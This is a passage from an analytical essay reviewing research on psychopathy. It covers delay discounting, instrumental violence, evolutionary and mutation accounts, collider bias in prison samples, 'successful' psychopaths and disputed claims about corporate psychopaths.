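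These links are weak, and West and colleagues did not adjust the facets for one another. They controlled for other kinds of impulsiveness, such as acting rashly when excited, but a callous person who is also irresponsible would still contribute to both results. Their study therefore cannot show whether callous people who live orderly lives are also impatient.

Burghoorn, Roelofs and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *Intertemporal Impatience Across Mental Health in a Community Sample*. They asked 899 Dutch adults in their thirties to choose between €100 today and various larger sums in a year. They grouped the participants' questionnaire results into broad dimensions, one for impulsivity and another for antisocial traits (psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and greed). Impatience was linked to impulsivity (coefficient .12) but not reliably to antisocial traits. The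 sample was large enough to give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a link as strong as the one West and colleagues found for callousness.

The Dutch result supports the idea of a patient agent that does not care about others, but the participants scored low on psychopathy, averaging 8.5 on a scale from 4 to 36. Their scores came from four questions, and the money was hypothetical.

An older experiment with prisoners and real money gives a similar hint. Sebalo and colleagues describe how 158 men, 73 of them psychopathic, could press one button right away or wait for another that paid out more often. Among men with low anxiety, those with psychopathy took the quick option less often than those without it. Low-anxiety psychopathic men resemble the primary psychopaths who are supposed to lack concern for others, so their patience is more relevant here than the average for all the psychopathic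 men. But Sebalo and colleagues rated this study the poorest in their review, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### Violence with a purpose

Studies of violence seem to show psychopathic people acting with much more forethought. Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, a response to provocation or frustration, from instrumental or proactive aggression, which *Why Do They Do It?* (2025) defines as unemotional action aimed at a personal goal. Punching someone for an insult is reactive, while beating up a witness to stop him testifying is instrumental.

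In 2002, Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter applied this distinction to 125 imprisoned killers in Canada. They classed about 93 per cent of the killings by psychopathic offenders as primarily instrumental, rather than the result of a lost temper, compared with about 48 per cent of those by other offenders.

But an instrumental killing need not be planned. Woodworth and Porter's definition combined premeditation with an outside goal and the absence of a strong emotional reaction beforehand. A killing by a man who feels little will therefore look more instrumental even if he planned nothing, and raters who read that he showed no distress may assume that he had thought it through. A cold description of the crime in the case file can also raise both his checklist score and the rating of the killing as instrumental, because it suggests callousness as well as purpose. The robbery for beer money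 was instrumental too, because the man wanted cash and was not angry with the attendant, but he seems to have planned it only as he picked up a piece of wood.

Better evidence of forethought comes from studies that measure patience separately. Sebalo and colleagues describe 146 former prisoners whose impatience about money was associated with reactive but not proactive criminal thinking. Burghoorn and colleagues found that impatient people reported slightly more reactive aggression, but found no significant link between impatience and proactive aggression. People who hurt others for gain are apparently not especially short-sighted. In an American study that Sebalo and colleagues mention, people with strong aggressive or sadistic traits were more willing than others to give up doing a little harm now to do more later.

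### Ability, attention or preference

A psychopathic man who keeps losing may be unable to learn from his losses, fail to notice them in time, or notice them and not mind. Only the first two are forms of incompetence, because an agent that doesn't mind its losses can still pursue short-term ends very effectively.

Of the three explanations, an inability to learn is the least convincing as a general one. Psychopathic offenders learned about rewards normally in Blair's task, a pause improved their play in Newman's, and the evidence that they ignore the size of a punishment has not held up well. Inattention explains the effect of the pause better. It also fits Shane and Groat's finding that psychopathic offenders respond more normally to emotional pictures when asked to make responding to them their main task. Shane and Groat distinguish being unable to do something from simply not doing it,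 and note that their results are consistent with Newman's theory.

Inattention can still have serious consequences. If a man uses an ability only when a researcher makes him wait five seconds, it will not keep him out of prison, because nobody imposes that pause before a robbery. He is less strategically competent than his test scores suggest.

Preference is harder to rule out as an explanation for choices about time. A high discount rate is not a mistake in itself, but the formula implies that people with high rates will often reverse their own plans. Suppose someone with a k of 0.02 can have $70 on a certain day or $100 a month later. A year beforehand, the two offers are worth about $8.40 and $11.20 to him, so he plans to wait. When the day arrives, they are worth $70 and $62.50, so he takes the $70. Someone with a k of 0.001 would wait in both cases. The man with the higher rate has failed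 by his own earlier standards, although he did what he preferred at each moment.

Two of the experiments in Sebalo's review suggest that steep discounting depends partly on what people are thinking about when they choose. Prisoners who watched someone else choose delayed rewards chose them more often themselves for up to a month. People with a cocaine problem, some of whom had been in prison, became more patient when they imagined their own future. Neither experiment studied psychopathic people separately. A more direct test would ask callous people, both impulsive and self-controlled, what they would choose a year from now, and then make them the same offer a year later.

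## Is short-term behaviour an evolved strategy or a defect?

Psychopathic people may take quick rewards because of a defect, or because evolution favoured some people who did so. Several psychologists defend the evolutionary explanation, arguing that ancestors who took risks, exploited others and moved on left enough descendants for the pattern to survive. If they are right, a psychopathic man may be carrying out this strategy competently, although his behaviour looks foolish to a psychologist.

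Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, treat mental disorder as "harmful dysfunction", meaning that a mental mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do and the failure causes harm. It is generally accepted that psychopathy is harmful, so the dispute is about whether it involves such a failure.

### Fast and slow lives

Life-history theory, a branch of evolutionary biology, studies how animals divide their limited time and energy among growing, mating and raising young. Some species mature early, have many offspring and die young, while others do the reverse. Many psychologists apply the same contrast to people. They describe a "fast" pattern of early sex, many partners, little parenting and impatience, and expect it in people who grew up in dangerous or unpredictable surroundings.

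Suppose an animal can have one offspring now, or keep growing and have two in five years. If its yearly risk of death is 2 per cent, it has a 90 per cent chance of living that long, so waiting produces 1.81 offspring on average. If the risk is 20 per cent, its chance of surviving is 33 per cent, and waiting produces 0.66. Waiting produces more offspring on average only if the yearly risk is below about 13 per cent.

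The same calculation applies to a person who may not live to collect a payment. But the risk of death alone can't explain why the New Zealand prisoners required $8,183 in a year to give up $1,000 now. Their chance of dying within the year would have had to be 88 per cent.

The calculation is also a poor guide to evolution. Nettle and Frankenhuis point out in *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology* (2020) that a risk of death that is the same for everyone has no direct effect on which traits selection favours. In the example, raising the risk from 2 to 20 per cent cuts the patient animal's expected offspring by 64 per cent. But if the higher risk applies at every age, the whole population is also 64 per cent smaller after five years than it would have been, so the patient animal's offspring make up the same share of it as before. Danger can still favour a fast life indirectly,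 for example by changing how crowded the population is, but biologists have to work out whether it does case by case.

### Cheating that pays while it is rare

The best-known evolutionary account of psychopathy is *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), by the psychologist Linda Mealey. She starts with emotions such as guilt and sympathy, which make people pass up easy gains. People can often get more by cheating than by cooperating in the short run, but others avoid known cheats. Social emotions keep most people honest enough to protect their reputations, and visible signs of these emotions help others decide whom to trust. Someone who can fake the signs without having the feelings can exploit that trust. He will do best when cheats are rare, because few people will be on their guard.

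For example, suppose two honest people who do business share a gain of 20 equally. A cheat who fools an honest partner takes all 20. If the partner detects him, neither gets anything, and two cheats also get nothing. People become warier as cheats become more common, so each additional percentage point of cheats raises the chance of detection by 12.5 percentage points.

| Cheats in the population | Chance that an honest partner detects a cheat | Average gain of a cheat | Average gain of an honest person |
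|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5% | 17.3 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 25% | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| 4% | 50% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 6% | 75% | 4.7 | 9.4 |

If people who gain more also have more children, and the children take after them, cheats will spread when they are below 4 per cent of the population and decline when they are above it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The 4 per cent figure comes from made-up numbers, but it is close to Mealey's estimate that 3 to 4 per cent of men are sociopaths, her word for psychopaths. The balance depends on people becoming warier as cheats become more common. If the chance of detection stayed at 12.5 per cent, cheats would always gain more than honest people and keep spreading.

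Mealey proposes that primary and secondary psychopaths have different origins. Primary psychopathy is largely genetic, and the people who have it make up a small, steady share of every society. Secondary psychopaths have a weaker genetic disposition and turn to cheating when they are at a disadvantage in competition for resources and partners, so their numbers vary with social conditions.

A cheat in the example need not be impatient, since a patient embezzler would collect the same 20. A cheat who expects people to find him out has some reason to hurry, because he has less to gain from staying where he is. Even so, the theory explains callous deceit much better than it explains robbing a petrol station to avoid a walk.

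Glenn, Kurzban and Raine (2011), in *Evolutionary Theory and Psychopathy*, compared two evolutionary accounts of psychopathy with the view that it results from accumulated harmful mutations, and found the evidence too weak to choose among the three. Crusio (2004), in a reply to Mealey, also called *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, argued that at least one other hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well.

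### Partners, children and victims

A fast strategy should affect people's sex lives and families. PsyPost's *Psychopathy associated with complex reproductive success trade-offs and harsh childhood environments* (2018) describes a study of 320 parents by the psychologist Janko Međedović. The more psychopathic parents put more effort into finding sexual partners and less into caring for their children. Studies that use the PCL-R are less informative about this because promiscuity and several short marriages are themselves checklist items.

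Međedović and Hromatko (2025), in *Adaptiveness of dark personalities*, surveyed 690 Croatian adults. Psychopathy was almost uncorrelated with the number of children people had and with their age when they had the first (both r = -.01). It was linked to both only after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, economic status, the size of the place where people lived and other dark traits. Each additional standard deviation of psychopathy was then associated with about 11 per cent more children, or 0.15 of a child, and with having the first child about eight months earlier.

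The adjustment makes these results hard to interpret. Psychopathy correlated .55 with sadism, and sadistic people had fewer children, so the adjusted figures describe psychopathic people who are less sadistic than psychopathic people usually are. Many participants were also young enough to have more children.

Other studies disagree. PsyPost's *Psychopathic personality traits can enhance evolutionary fitness, new research suggests* (2017) reports that among 181 Serbian convicts, manipulative and grandiose men had more children, while callous men did so only if they came from harsh environments. But PsyPost's *Fertility outcomes differ among Dark Tetrad traits in criminal populations* describes a later study of criminals by Međedović, in which psychopathy reduced the number of children through its link with criminal behaviour. Kara-Yakoubian (2023), in *Psychopathic men have more children,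 study finds*, describes a community sample in which psychopathy was linked to having more children for men but not for women. In their review *Is it good to be bad?* (2022), Ene, Wong and Salali conclude that psychopathy involves trade-offs between having more children and living longer, and between the number of children and how well they do.

Even a reliable link between psychopathy and having more children would be weak evidence that psychopathy evolved because it was useful. Impulsive people may have more children today because they are careless about contraception, which was not available for most of human evolution.

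Offenders' choice of victims better distinguishes an evolved strategy from a defect. Close relatives share many of a person's genes, so an evolved strategy of exploitation should largely spare them, whereas a general loss of restraint need not. In *Nepotistic patterns of violent psychopathy*, Krupp and Sewall report that the more psychopathic offenders were, the less closely related their victims were to them. This held when they excluded sexual assaults and offenders who had lived with relatives. If psychopathic men hold back from hurting their relatives, they are not equally indifferent to everyone. But they may just see less of their relatives than other offenders do.

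### Counting left-handers

Pullman and colleagues looked at handedness for signs that psychopathy is a disorder. Stress before birth and complications during it seem to make people slightly more likely to be left-handed or mixed-handed. Left- and mixed-handedness are also more common among people with schizophrenia than among healthy people (*d* = 0.24). If disturbed brain development causes psychopathy too, psychopathic people should be right-handed less often than other people. The researchers pooled 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people. In the table, a positive *d* means that left- or mixed-handedness was more common in the psychopathic group.

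| Comparison | People | *d* | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low scorers in the community | 757 | 0.14 | -0.04 to 0.32 |
| Psychopathic and other offenders | 966 | 0.09 | -0.05 to 0.23 |
| Psychopathic and other psychiatric patients | 95 | -0.10 | -0.80 to 0.61 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Pullman and colleagues conclude that their results fail to support the disorder account and partly support the evolutionary one, but this overstates the support for the evolutionary account. The margin of error for the community samples includes 0.24, so psychopathic people could differ from others as much as people with schizophrenia do. Pullman and colleagues also expected ordinary persistent offenders to show signs of disturbed development. If psychopathy is an adaptation, those offenders should therefore have been right-handed less often than psychopathic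 offenders, but they were not.

The link between handedness and Factor 1 of the PCL-R depends on whether the analysis includes one study, which supplied 420 of the 626 participants. With that study excluded as an outlier, offenders high on Factor 1 were less likely to be left-handed or mixed-handed (*d* = -0.27), but including it reverses the direction (*d* = 0.10). Offenders high on Factor 2 were more likely to be left-handed or mixed-handed (*d* = 0.16). This result and the -0.27 for Factor 1 both narrowly missed significance. Opposite results for the two factors would fit the idea that callous manipulation is a healthy strategy and impulsiveness a defect, but they appear only when the large study is left out.

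The link between handedness and mental disorder has broader support. PsyPost's *Non-right-handedness is more common across multiple mental health conditions* describes a review by Packheiser, Borawski and colleagues (2025) of 402 datasets covering more than 202,000 people. But a disorder that begins in later childhood might not affect handedness, so normal handedness in psychopaths would not prove that psychopathy is an adaptation.

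### From species to individuals

Zietsch and Sidari (2019), in *A critique of life history approaches to human trait covariation*, object to using a theory about species to explain differences between people. Humans are taller than rabbits because selection acted differently on their ancestors over many generations. Two brothers have the same ancestors, and differ in height largely because each inherited a different random mixture of their parents' genes. Selection can give a species a set of traits that work well together, but sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes behind individual differences every generation, so a callous, impatient and promiscuous man may have a son who inherits only the impatience.

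Trade-offs do not solve this problem. People make more mistakes when they type faster than usual, yet fast typists tend to be more accurate than slow ones because they are better at typing. A person who puts more effort into mating has less left for parenting, but someone with plenty of energy and money may do more of both than others. Zietsch and Sidari cite a meta-analysis of animal studies in which traits that should have gone together within a species had an average correlation of only .06.

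Zietsch and Sidari cite a twin study in which genes accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in a measure of fast and slow living, and the home that twins shared accounted for none. This is evidence against a reply psychologists could make, that childhood experience rather than genes coordinates the traits. Nettle and Frankenhuis argue that a high death rate that affects only children should, if anything, favour slower lives. They also found the fast–slow contrast in all 20 of the recent psychology papers they sampled but in only 2 of 20 papers on other species.

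Woodley of Menie, Luoto and colleagues reanalysed some of the evidence and rejected several of Zietsch and Sidari's arguments. Del Giudice (2020), who also defends the approach, replied to Zietsch and Sidari too, but conceded that researchers had treated tentative hypotheses as established.

Mealey's theory avoids part of this criticism, because frequency-dependent selection can maintain differences within a species. But the genetic variants it maintains should be fairly common, whereas Zietsch and Sidari report that rare variants contribute disproportionately to complex human traits. We would expect this pattern if selection were gradually removing harmful mutations. These findings concern human traits in general, so they are only indirect evidence against Mealey's theory.

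### Mutations and bad childhoods

The mutation account holds that psychopathic people have more harmful mutations than others, or worse ones. Such mutations usually damage several traits at once, so psychopathy should occur with lower intelligence and other signs of poor development. Its correlation with IQ is negative, as predicted, but only about -.07. Pullman and colleagues also describe a 2001 study by Lalumière's team in which offenders who were more psychopathic had fewer birth complications, and psychopathic offenders' bodies were as symmetrical as those of non-offenders. Psychopathy therefore shows little sign of widespread damage, though mutations with narrower effects could still contribute.

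A bad childhood explains impulsive offending better than it explains callousness. Pullman and colleagues cite research in which a bad home predicted misconduct in young people generally, but not in callous ones. Genes and upbringing also interact. In adoption studies that Mealey reviews, children had a far higher risk of criminal behaviour if they had both a criminal biological parent and a seriously disturbed adoptive parent than if they had only one of these.

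It is hard to tell whether a harsh childhood damages self-control or triggers an evolved response to danger, because either could make people impatient. To support the evolutionary explanation, researchers would need to show that impatient people leave more surviving descendants than patient people in harsh surroundings.

### Whose success?

If impatience is part of an evolved strategy, psychopathic people may pursue short-term ends competently. Their short-termism would then come from human evolution, not from the lack of concern itself, so an uncaring agent with a different origin need not share it. The mutation account has a similar implication, because a mutation could make someone both callous and rash without the callousness causing the rashness. Watson suspected that short-termism and lack of concern have the same cause, which would make short-termism a more serious problem for uncaring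 agents in general.

However, reproductive success is different from personal success. A penniless prisoner with six children has done well in evolutionary terms, even if he never wanted children and desperately wants to be free. A strategy that evolved long ago may also have stopped working. Robbing a stranger and moving on was probably safer before there were police forces, cameras and criminal records.

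## How studying prisoners distorts the picture

Gao and Raine (2010) point out in *Successful and Unsuccessful Psychopaths* that most studies of psychopathic people have dealt with imprisoned men, all of whom were caught. If callous people who plan carefully tend to stay free, studying prisoners will give a misleading picture of callous people in general.

Prisoners are probably a small minority of psychopathic people. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) reports a survey of 638 people in British homes, which put the rate of psychopathy at 0.6 per cent, with a margin of error from 0.2 to 1.6 per cent. *Psychopathy to Altruism* gives an estimate of about 8 per cent for male prisoners in England and Wales. Roughly one adult in 500 there is in prison, so a million adults would include about 160 psychopathic prisoners and 6,000 psychopathic people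 living at home. Even if the household rate were 0.2 per cent, prisoners would make up only about 7 per cent of all psychopathic people. Some of those living at home will have been in prison before, so the number who have never been there is smaller.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 10 per cent do not care about others and 20 per cent have poor self-control. Poor self-control is as common among uncaring people as among everyone else. People with neither trait have a 1 per cent risk of going to prison, and people with only one have a 5 per cent risk. The table shows who goes to prison if the risk for people with both traits is 25 per cent, and if it is 9 per cent.

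| Group | People | Prisoners if both traits give 25% | Prisoners if both traits give 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 7,200 | 72 | 72 |
| Poor self-control only | 1,800 | 90 | 90 |
| Uncaring only | 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 200 | 50 | 18 |

At 25 per cent, 50 of the 90 uncaring prisoners (56 per cent) have poor self-control, compared with 20 per cent of uncaring people in general. A psychologist who met uncaring people only in prison would therefore think them far more impulsive than they are. But 90 of the other 162 prisoners (also 56 per cent) have poor self-control, so a comparison with other inmates would correctly show no link between the two traits.

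At 9 per cent, that comparison is misleading too. Only 18 of the 58 uncaring prisoners, or 31 per cent, have poor self-control, compared with still 56 per cent of the other prisoners. Uncaring prisoners now look better controlled than other prisoners, although uncaring people in general are not better controlled than other people. Many of the other prisoners are there because of poor self-control, whereas an uncaring man may be there because he was uncaring.

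Statisticians call this collider bias, which arises when researchers select people by something that both traits affect, here imprisonment. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) derive a rule for its direction in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*. Selection creates no link between two unrelated traits if their effects on the risk of being selected multiply. Here each trait makes prison five times as likely, so there would be no false link if people with both were 25 times as likely to be imprisoned. If their risk is lower than that, the traits will appear negatively linked among prisoners, and if it is higher, positively linked. If people with both traits had a 40 per cent risk, for example, 67 per cent of uncaring prisoners would have poor self-control.

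If the risk for someone with both traits is 9 per cent, the risks add up instead, because each trait adds 4 percentage points to the baseline of 1 per cent. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) shows that causes which add up in this way always produce a spurious negative link among the people selected.

The size of the distortion follows from a formula for the risk of prison:

P(prison) = exp(δ₀ + δ₁U + δ₂C + δ₃UC)

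U is 1 for uncaring people and 0 for everyone else, and C is 1 for people with poor self-control and 0 for everyone else. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, explain that the bias in a standard analysis (logistic regression) is proportional to δ₃. In the example, δ₃ is 0 when people with both traits have a 25 per cent risk and about -1.02 when they have a 9 per cent risk. A δ₃ of -1.02 multiplies the odds ratio between the traits by 0.36, so selection can hide a real link as well as create a false one. If uncaring people in the general population had 2.8 times other people's odds of poor self-control, there would be no link among prisoners in the 9 per cent case.

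Prison data can therefore mislead in either direction, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the traits combine to put people in prison.

### Which case is more realistic?

Research on violence offers limited evidence about how these risks combine. Camp, Skeem and colleagues (2010), in *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact*, pooled 32 results from 10,555 people. They tested whether callous and manipulative traits raise the risk of violence more in people who are also disinhibited and antisocial, and found no interaction (*d* = .00). Researchers usually test for such interactions on the scale of odds. If the two traits in the example had independent effects on the odds of prison, people with both would have a risk of about 21.5 per cent. Poor self-control would then affect 52 per cent of uncaring prisoners and 56 per cent of the rest, which is a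 small distortion. But people also go to prison for crimes such as fraud and drug dealing, where the risks may combine differently.

Psychopathy has nearly the same weak correlations with IQ and inhibition in prisons as outside them. This is also fairly reassuring, since a large distortion from studying prisoners would probably have made the correlations differ. However, they are based on total psychopathy scores, so selection could still distort the results for callousness.

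Prisoners also differ from other people in ways that have little to do with personality. *Some with psychopathic traits stay out of trouble* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which higher social status and close parental supervision reduced offending among people with strong psychopathic traits. Prison samples will therefore tend to leave out callous people from comfortable, watchful families. A psychologist may then blame callousness for problems that come from a poor education or a chaotic home.

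### "Looking after number one"

The psychologist Cathy Widom tried to recruit psychopathic people outside institutions so that researchers could separate the effects of psychopathy from those of being locked up (Widom, 1977, *Methodology for Studying Noninstitutionalized Psychopaths*). Her advertisement in a Boston counterculture newspaper asked for "charming, aggressive, carefree people" who were irresponsible but knew how to manage others and were good at "looking after number one". She studied 23 men and 5 women who replied, whose median age was about 26.

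The people Widom studied were not especially successful. Gao and Raine report that 64 per cent had been arrested as adults, though only 18 per cent had been convicted, and 21 per cent had been psychiatric inpatients. Most came from the lower social classes. Widom thought the more successful psychopath might be someone whom the police often arrest but the courts rarely convict.

Her study also cannot show whether callous people in general are impulsive, because her advertisement asked for people who were "impulsively irresponsible". Patient, callous people had little reason to reply, and cautious ones were unlikely to volunteer to let a psychologist examine them.

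Gao and Raine describe several studies that followed Widom's example, with mixed results. In 1985 Widom and Newman recruited 40 people near Bloomington, Indiana. These volunteers were better educated, fewer of them had been arrested (41 per cent), and they did not have the trouble waiting for rewards that researchers had found in psychopathic prisoners. In 1994 Belmore and Quinsey compared 15 volunteers who had strong psychopathic traits with 15 who did not. Those with strong traits were more impulsive and did worse at a card game in which players have to notice mounting losses. But 93 per cent of the volunteers recruited through the advertisement had been in prison or jail.

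For *An empirical investigation of psychopathy in a noninstitutionalized and noncriminal sample* (2006), DeMatteo, Heilbrun and Marczyk also recruited volunteers through advertisements. The 54 volunteers showed the personality traits of Factor 1 more strongly than the conduct measured by Factor 2. This would make sense if prisons mainly hold people high in Factor 2, though an advertisement that describes psychopathy in flattering terms might also disproportionately attract charming people. About 60 per cent of the sample, which the title describes as noncriminal, reported having been arrested.

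In a 1983 study, Sutker and Allain used a personality questionnaire to identify eight medical students as "adaptive sociopaths". Seven of them admitted to an arrest, compared with two of the eight students in the comparison group. The "adaptive sociopaths" were more impulsive on a maze test but no less empathic, so they are doubtful examples of people who do not care about others. The questionnaire is also a poor measure of callousness.

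Random sampling would avoid the problem of volunteers, but it is expensive. At the rate found in the British household survey, a sample of 638 people would include about four psychopaths, so a researcher who wanted 30 would have to assess about 5,000.

### Convicted and unconvicted psychopaths

Comparing convicted and unconvicted psychopaths directly is more informative than studying either group alone. Ishikawa et al. (2001) made the best-known comparison in *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*. They recruited from temporary employment agencies, where they expected psychopaths to be more common, and checked official records for convictions. Their sample had 16 psychopaths with at least one conviction, 13 with none and 26 people who were not psychopathic.

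The researchers recorded the participants' bodily reactions during a task meant to stir their emotions. The heart responded less to stress in convicted psychopaths than in the comparison group, and it responded most in unconvicted psychopaths. The unconvicted men also did best at card sorting, although the three groups had similar IQs. This is roughly what Damasio's theory predicts, since someone whose body reacts strongly to danger should find danger easier to avoid. These results would also mean that callous people can still have the feelings that warn them off a bad risk.

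But groups of 13 and 16 are very small. A study of this size has only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and the differences it does detect will tend to look larger than they are. The unconvicted men had also scored lower on Factor 2, so they may have avoided conviction mainly by committing fewer or less reckless crimes. Some may also have been lucky. And people who depend on temporary work are not an obvious group in which to study success, even if they are good at avoiding conviction.

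Further results from the same laboratory agree with the first study. Convicted psychopaths had less grey matter in the prefrontal cortex than other people, while unconvicted ones did not. However, some of this work used the same participants, so it does not independently confirm the first study. In a separate sample of 68 people, a brain response to unusual sounds was also weaker only in convicted psychopaths.

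Gao and Raine drew on these findings to propose that successful and unsuccessful psychopaths both lack emotional empathy, but that successful ones have normal or superior executive function, healthy responses to stress and a good understanding of other people's minds. In their theory, successful psychopaths therefore manipulate people and commit fraud, whereas unsuccessful ones turn to violence and get caught. If this is right, successful psychopaths are close to the capable, uncaring agent, and studies of prisoners have mostly missed them.

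Gao and Raine call their theory "very preliminary", and the evidence they review is mixed. Psychopathic volunteers and students often had the same weak reactions to unpleasant pictures and the same trouble learning from losses as psychopathic prisoners. Most of those studies did not check criminal records, so some participants may have been unsuccessful psychopaths who happened to be free at the time. A later study, *Psychophysiological and Neuropsychological Characteristics of Non-Incarcerated Adult Males* (Zimak, Suhr and Bolinger, 2014), also gave the theory only partial support. Male students with stronger psychopathic traits reacted less to emotional pictures and were worse at holding back a response, although they made marginally better choices about risk.

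Gao and Raine also treat psychopathic serial killers as "semi-successful", because some plan carefully and evade the police for years. Ted Bundy, for example, faked an arm injury to lure women to his car. But these studies include only killers whom the police eventually caught, not those who escaped detection.

### Young offenders who gained self-control

Emily Lasko and David Chester tested the idea that self-control holds psychopathic traits in check. *“Successful” psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses* (Young, 2020) reports that their data came from 1,354 American adolescents who had committed serious offences. Every six months for seven years, the participants answered questions about their psychopathic traits, their control of impulses and aggression, and any new crimes. Lasko and Chester counted those who did not reoffend as successful.

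*Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates 'successful' from 'unsuccessful' psychopaths* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that participants who were more grandiose and manipulative at the start gained self-control faster. The link between these traits and growth in impulse control was nearly twice as strong among participants who stayed out of trouble as among those who did not, and the link with growth in the suppression of aggression was more than twice as strong. The pattern held when the researchers changed how many new offences counted as failure, or used school enrolment as the measure of success.

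Lasko and Chester think that even the successful participants may have ended up with less self-control than their less psychopathic peers. Their self-control may therefore have grown faster only because it started lower. The participants also reported on themselves, and a manipulative teenager who wants to seem reformed has a reason to claim both better self-control and no new crimes. This alone could produce the pattern. The result also concerns grandiosity and manipulation rather than callousness, so it does not show that callous adolescents learn to control themselves.

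Neuroscience News' *Not all psychopaths are violent. Study reveals why some are ‘successful’ instead* quotes the researchers' admission that their participants were "not objectively 'successful'". All of them had already been through the courts, so the study shows how some offenders may stop offending, not how a callous person might avoid trouble from the beginning.

### Getting away with it

A criminal can also succeed by escaping detection. Aharoni and Kiehl (2013), in *Evading Justice*, asked 307 prisoners in confidence about 24 kinds of crime and worked out what share of their past crimes had gone undetected. The share was highest among men with moderate to high psychopathy scores. However, the antisocial and lifestyle traits predicted success, while callous and unemotional traits predicted failure.

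The use of a prison sample may explain why reckless men seemed to escape detection more often than cold ones, a result that would otherwise count against the idea of a capable psychopath. Everyone in the sample had been caught at least once. If the offence that put a man in prison counts, a man who has committed one crime has a success rate of zero, while a man who has committed 50 and been caught twice has a success rate of 96 per cent. Prolific offenders will therefore tend to look skilful even if each of their crimes was as likely to be detected as anyone else's.

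Boccio and Beaver (2018), in *Psychopathic personality traits and the successful criminal*, found that people outside prison with strong psychopathic traits committed more crimes and reported more arrests, but were no better at avoiding arrest for the crimes they committed. Charm may help some of them. PsyPost's *Charismatic people with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to evade detection* (2022) describes a study in which psychopathic traits were more strongly associated with getting away with misconduct among charismatic people. But the misconduct included cheating on a partner and abusing privileges at work, which are much easier to hide than robbery.

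### How much of the link with crime is real?

Psychopathic people might seem dangerous only because psychologists look for them in prisons. The most comprehensive evidence on this is *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, an umbrella review (a study that combines existing meta-analyses) by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo. It covers reoffending, violence in institutions and other aggression. The main calculation used 17 results from 10 meta-analyses, with about 77,000 participants, and gave a correlation of .284 between psychopathy and dangerousness. Someone above average in psychopathy therefore has about a 59 per cent chance of being above average in dangerousness.

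The link cannot come entirely from studying prisoners. Boccio and Beaver found more crime among high scorers in the general population. In the umbrella review, the correlation was also higher for questionnaires (.335), which researchers mostly use outside prison, than for clinicians' ratings (.210). Selection may even weaken the link in prison samples, because every prisoner has offended and psychopathy can only help to distinguish more serious offenders from less serious ones. However, the questionnaire figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the same person often reports both the traits and the aggression.

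A more serious problem is that past crime counts towards a person's PCL-R score, and people who have often broken the law are likely to do so again. The score could therefore predict reoffending even if the personality traits it includes did not. Gillespie and colleagues also point out that in some studies, raters used the same case files to score psychopathy and to count the misconduct those scores were supposed to predict.

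Camp and colleagues analysed the two halves of the checklist separately. Antisocial and disinhibited traits predicted violence with a *d* of .40, but charm, manipulation and callousness added only .11. Similarly, *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of research on prisoners' personalities, cites a meta-analysis of work on young people in which impulsivity was more strongly linked to delinquency than callousness was.

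The figure of .11 may understate the effect of callousness. If a man committed six robberies because he did not care about his victims, those robberies raise his antisocial score. Comparing him with other men who have equally long records then removes most of the effect of his callousness from the estimate. The callous-conning prisoners in Berlin, who were not especially impulsive, reoffended considerably more than ordinary offenders, so a lack of concern may matter more for crime in general than for violence.

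Studies that follow children over time could help to settle whether psychopathic traits or antisocial behaviour comes first, but their findings conflict. Gillespie and colleagues cite research in which children with psychopathic tendencies went on to do more serious and lasting harm than other children whose conduct was equally bad to begin with. They also cite a study in which changes in antisocial behaviour seemed to lead to changes in psychopathic traits, rather than the reverse, perhaps because children who often hurt people learn not to mind.

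Records of violence and arrest also miss much of the harm that a patient, uncaring person would probably do. Someone who cheats investors or turns colleagues against a rival may never appear in a study of dangerousness, and is more likely to be in an office than in prison.

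## Psychopathy among executives and professionals

Psychopathic people who hold good jobs would be better evidence of what an uncaring agent can achieve than psychopathic prisoners. A remark by Robert Hare did much to spread the popular belief that business is full of them. When asked a question at a Canadian Police Association meeting in 2002, he said that not all psychopaths are in prison and that some are in the boardroom. Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) explain in *Corporate Psychopathy* that the answer was casual, but that the questioner was a journalist whose story the international media soon picked up.

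The idea is plausible because some features of psychopathy may resemble the qualities companies look for in leaders (Palmen, 2021, *In Search of the Psychopathic Leader*). Grandiosity can pass for confidence, and someone who feels no remorse may seem tough enough to make unpopular decisions.

### The one-in-five claim

The best-known figure, that one in five chief executives is a psychopath, comes from a study of supply chain professionals, few if any of whom were chief executives. CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* took the figure from Nathan Brooks, a forensic psychologist who presented his research at a congress in Melbourne in September 2016. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, Brooks and his colleagues found "clinically significant" psychopathic traits in 21 per cent of the 261 professionals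 they studied. Procurious' *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?* describes them as supply chain managers who took part in a global survey.

In June 2017, the journal *Crime Psychology Review* retracted a paper containing the figure. Retraction Watch (2018) reports that the paper was a review of other work. Brooks's supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, had paraphrased a passage from another student's thesis, which she said she had mistaken for part of Brooks's. The passage described an existing theory, so the complaint did not concern the survey data, and the retraction does not show that the figure was wrong. In *Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships*, Croom, Fritzon and Brooks (2021) later reported on two samples of executives, one of them entirely from procurement, and again found more psychopathic traits than earlier studies had. The headline of Croom's (2021) commentary in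 Fortune, *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths*, gave a much lower figure.

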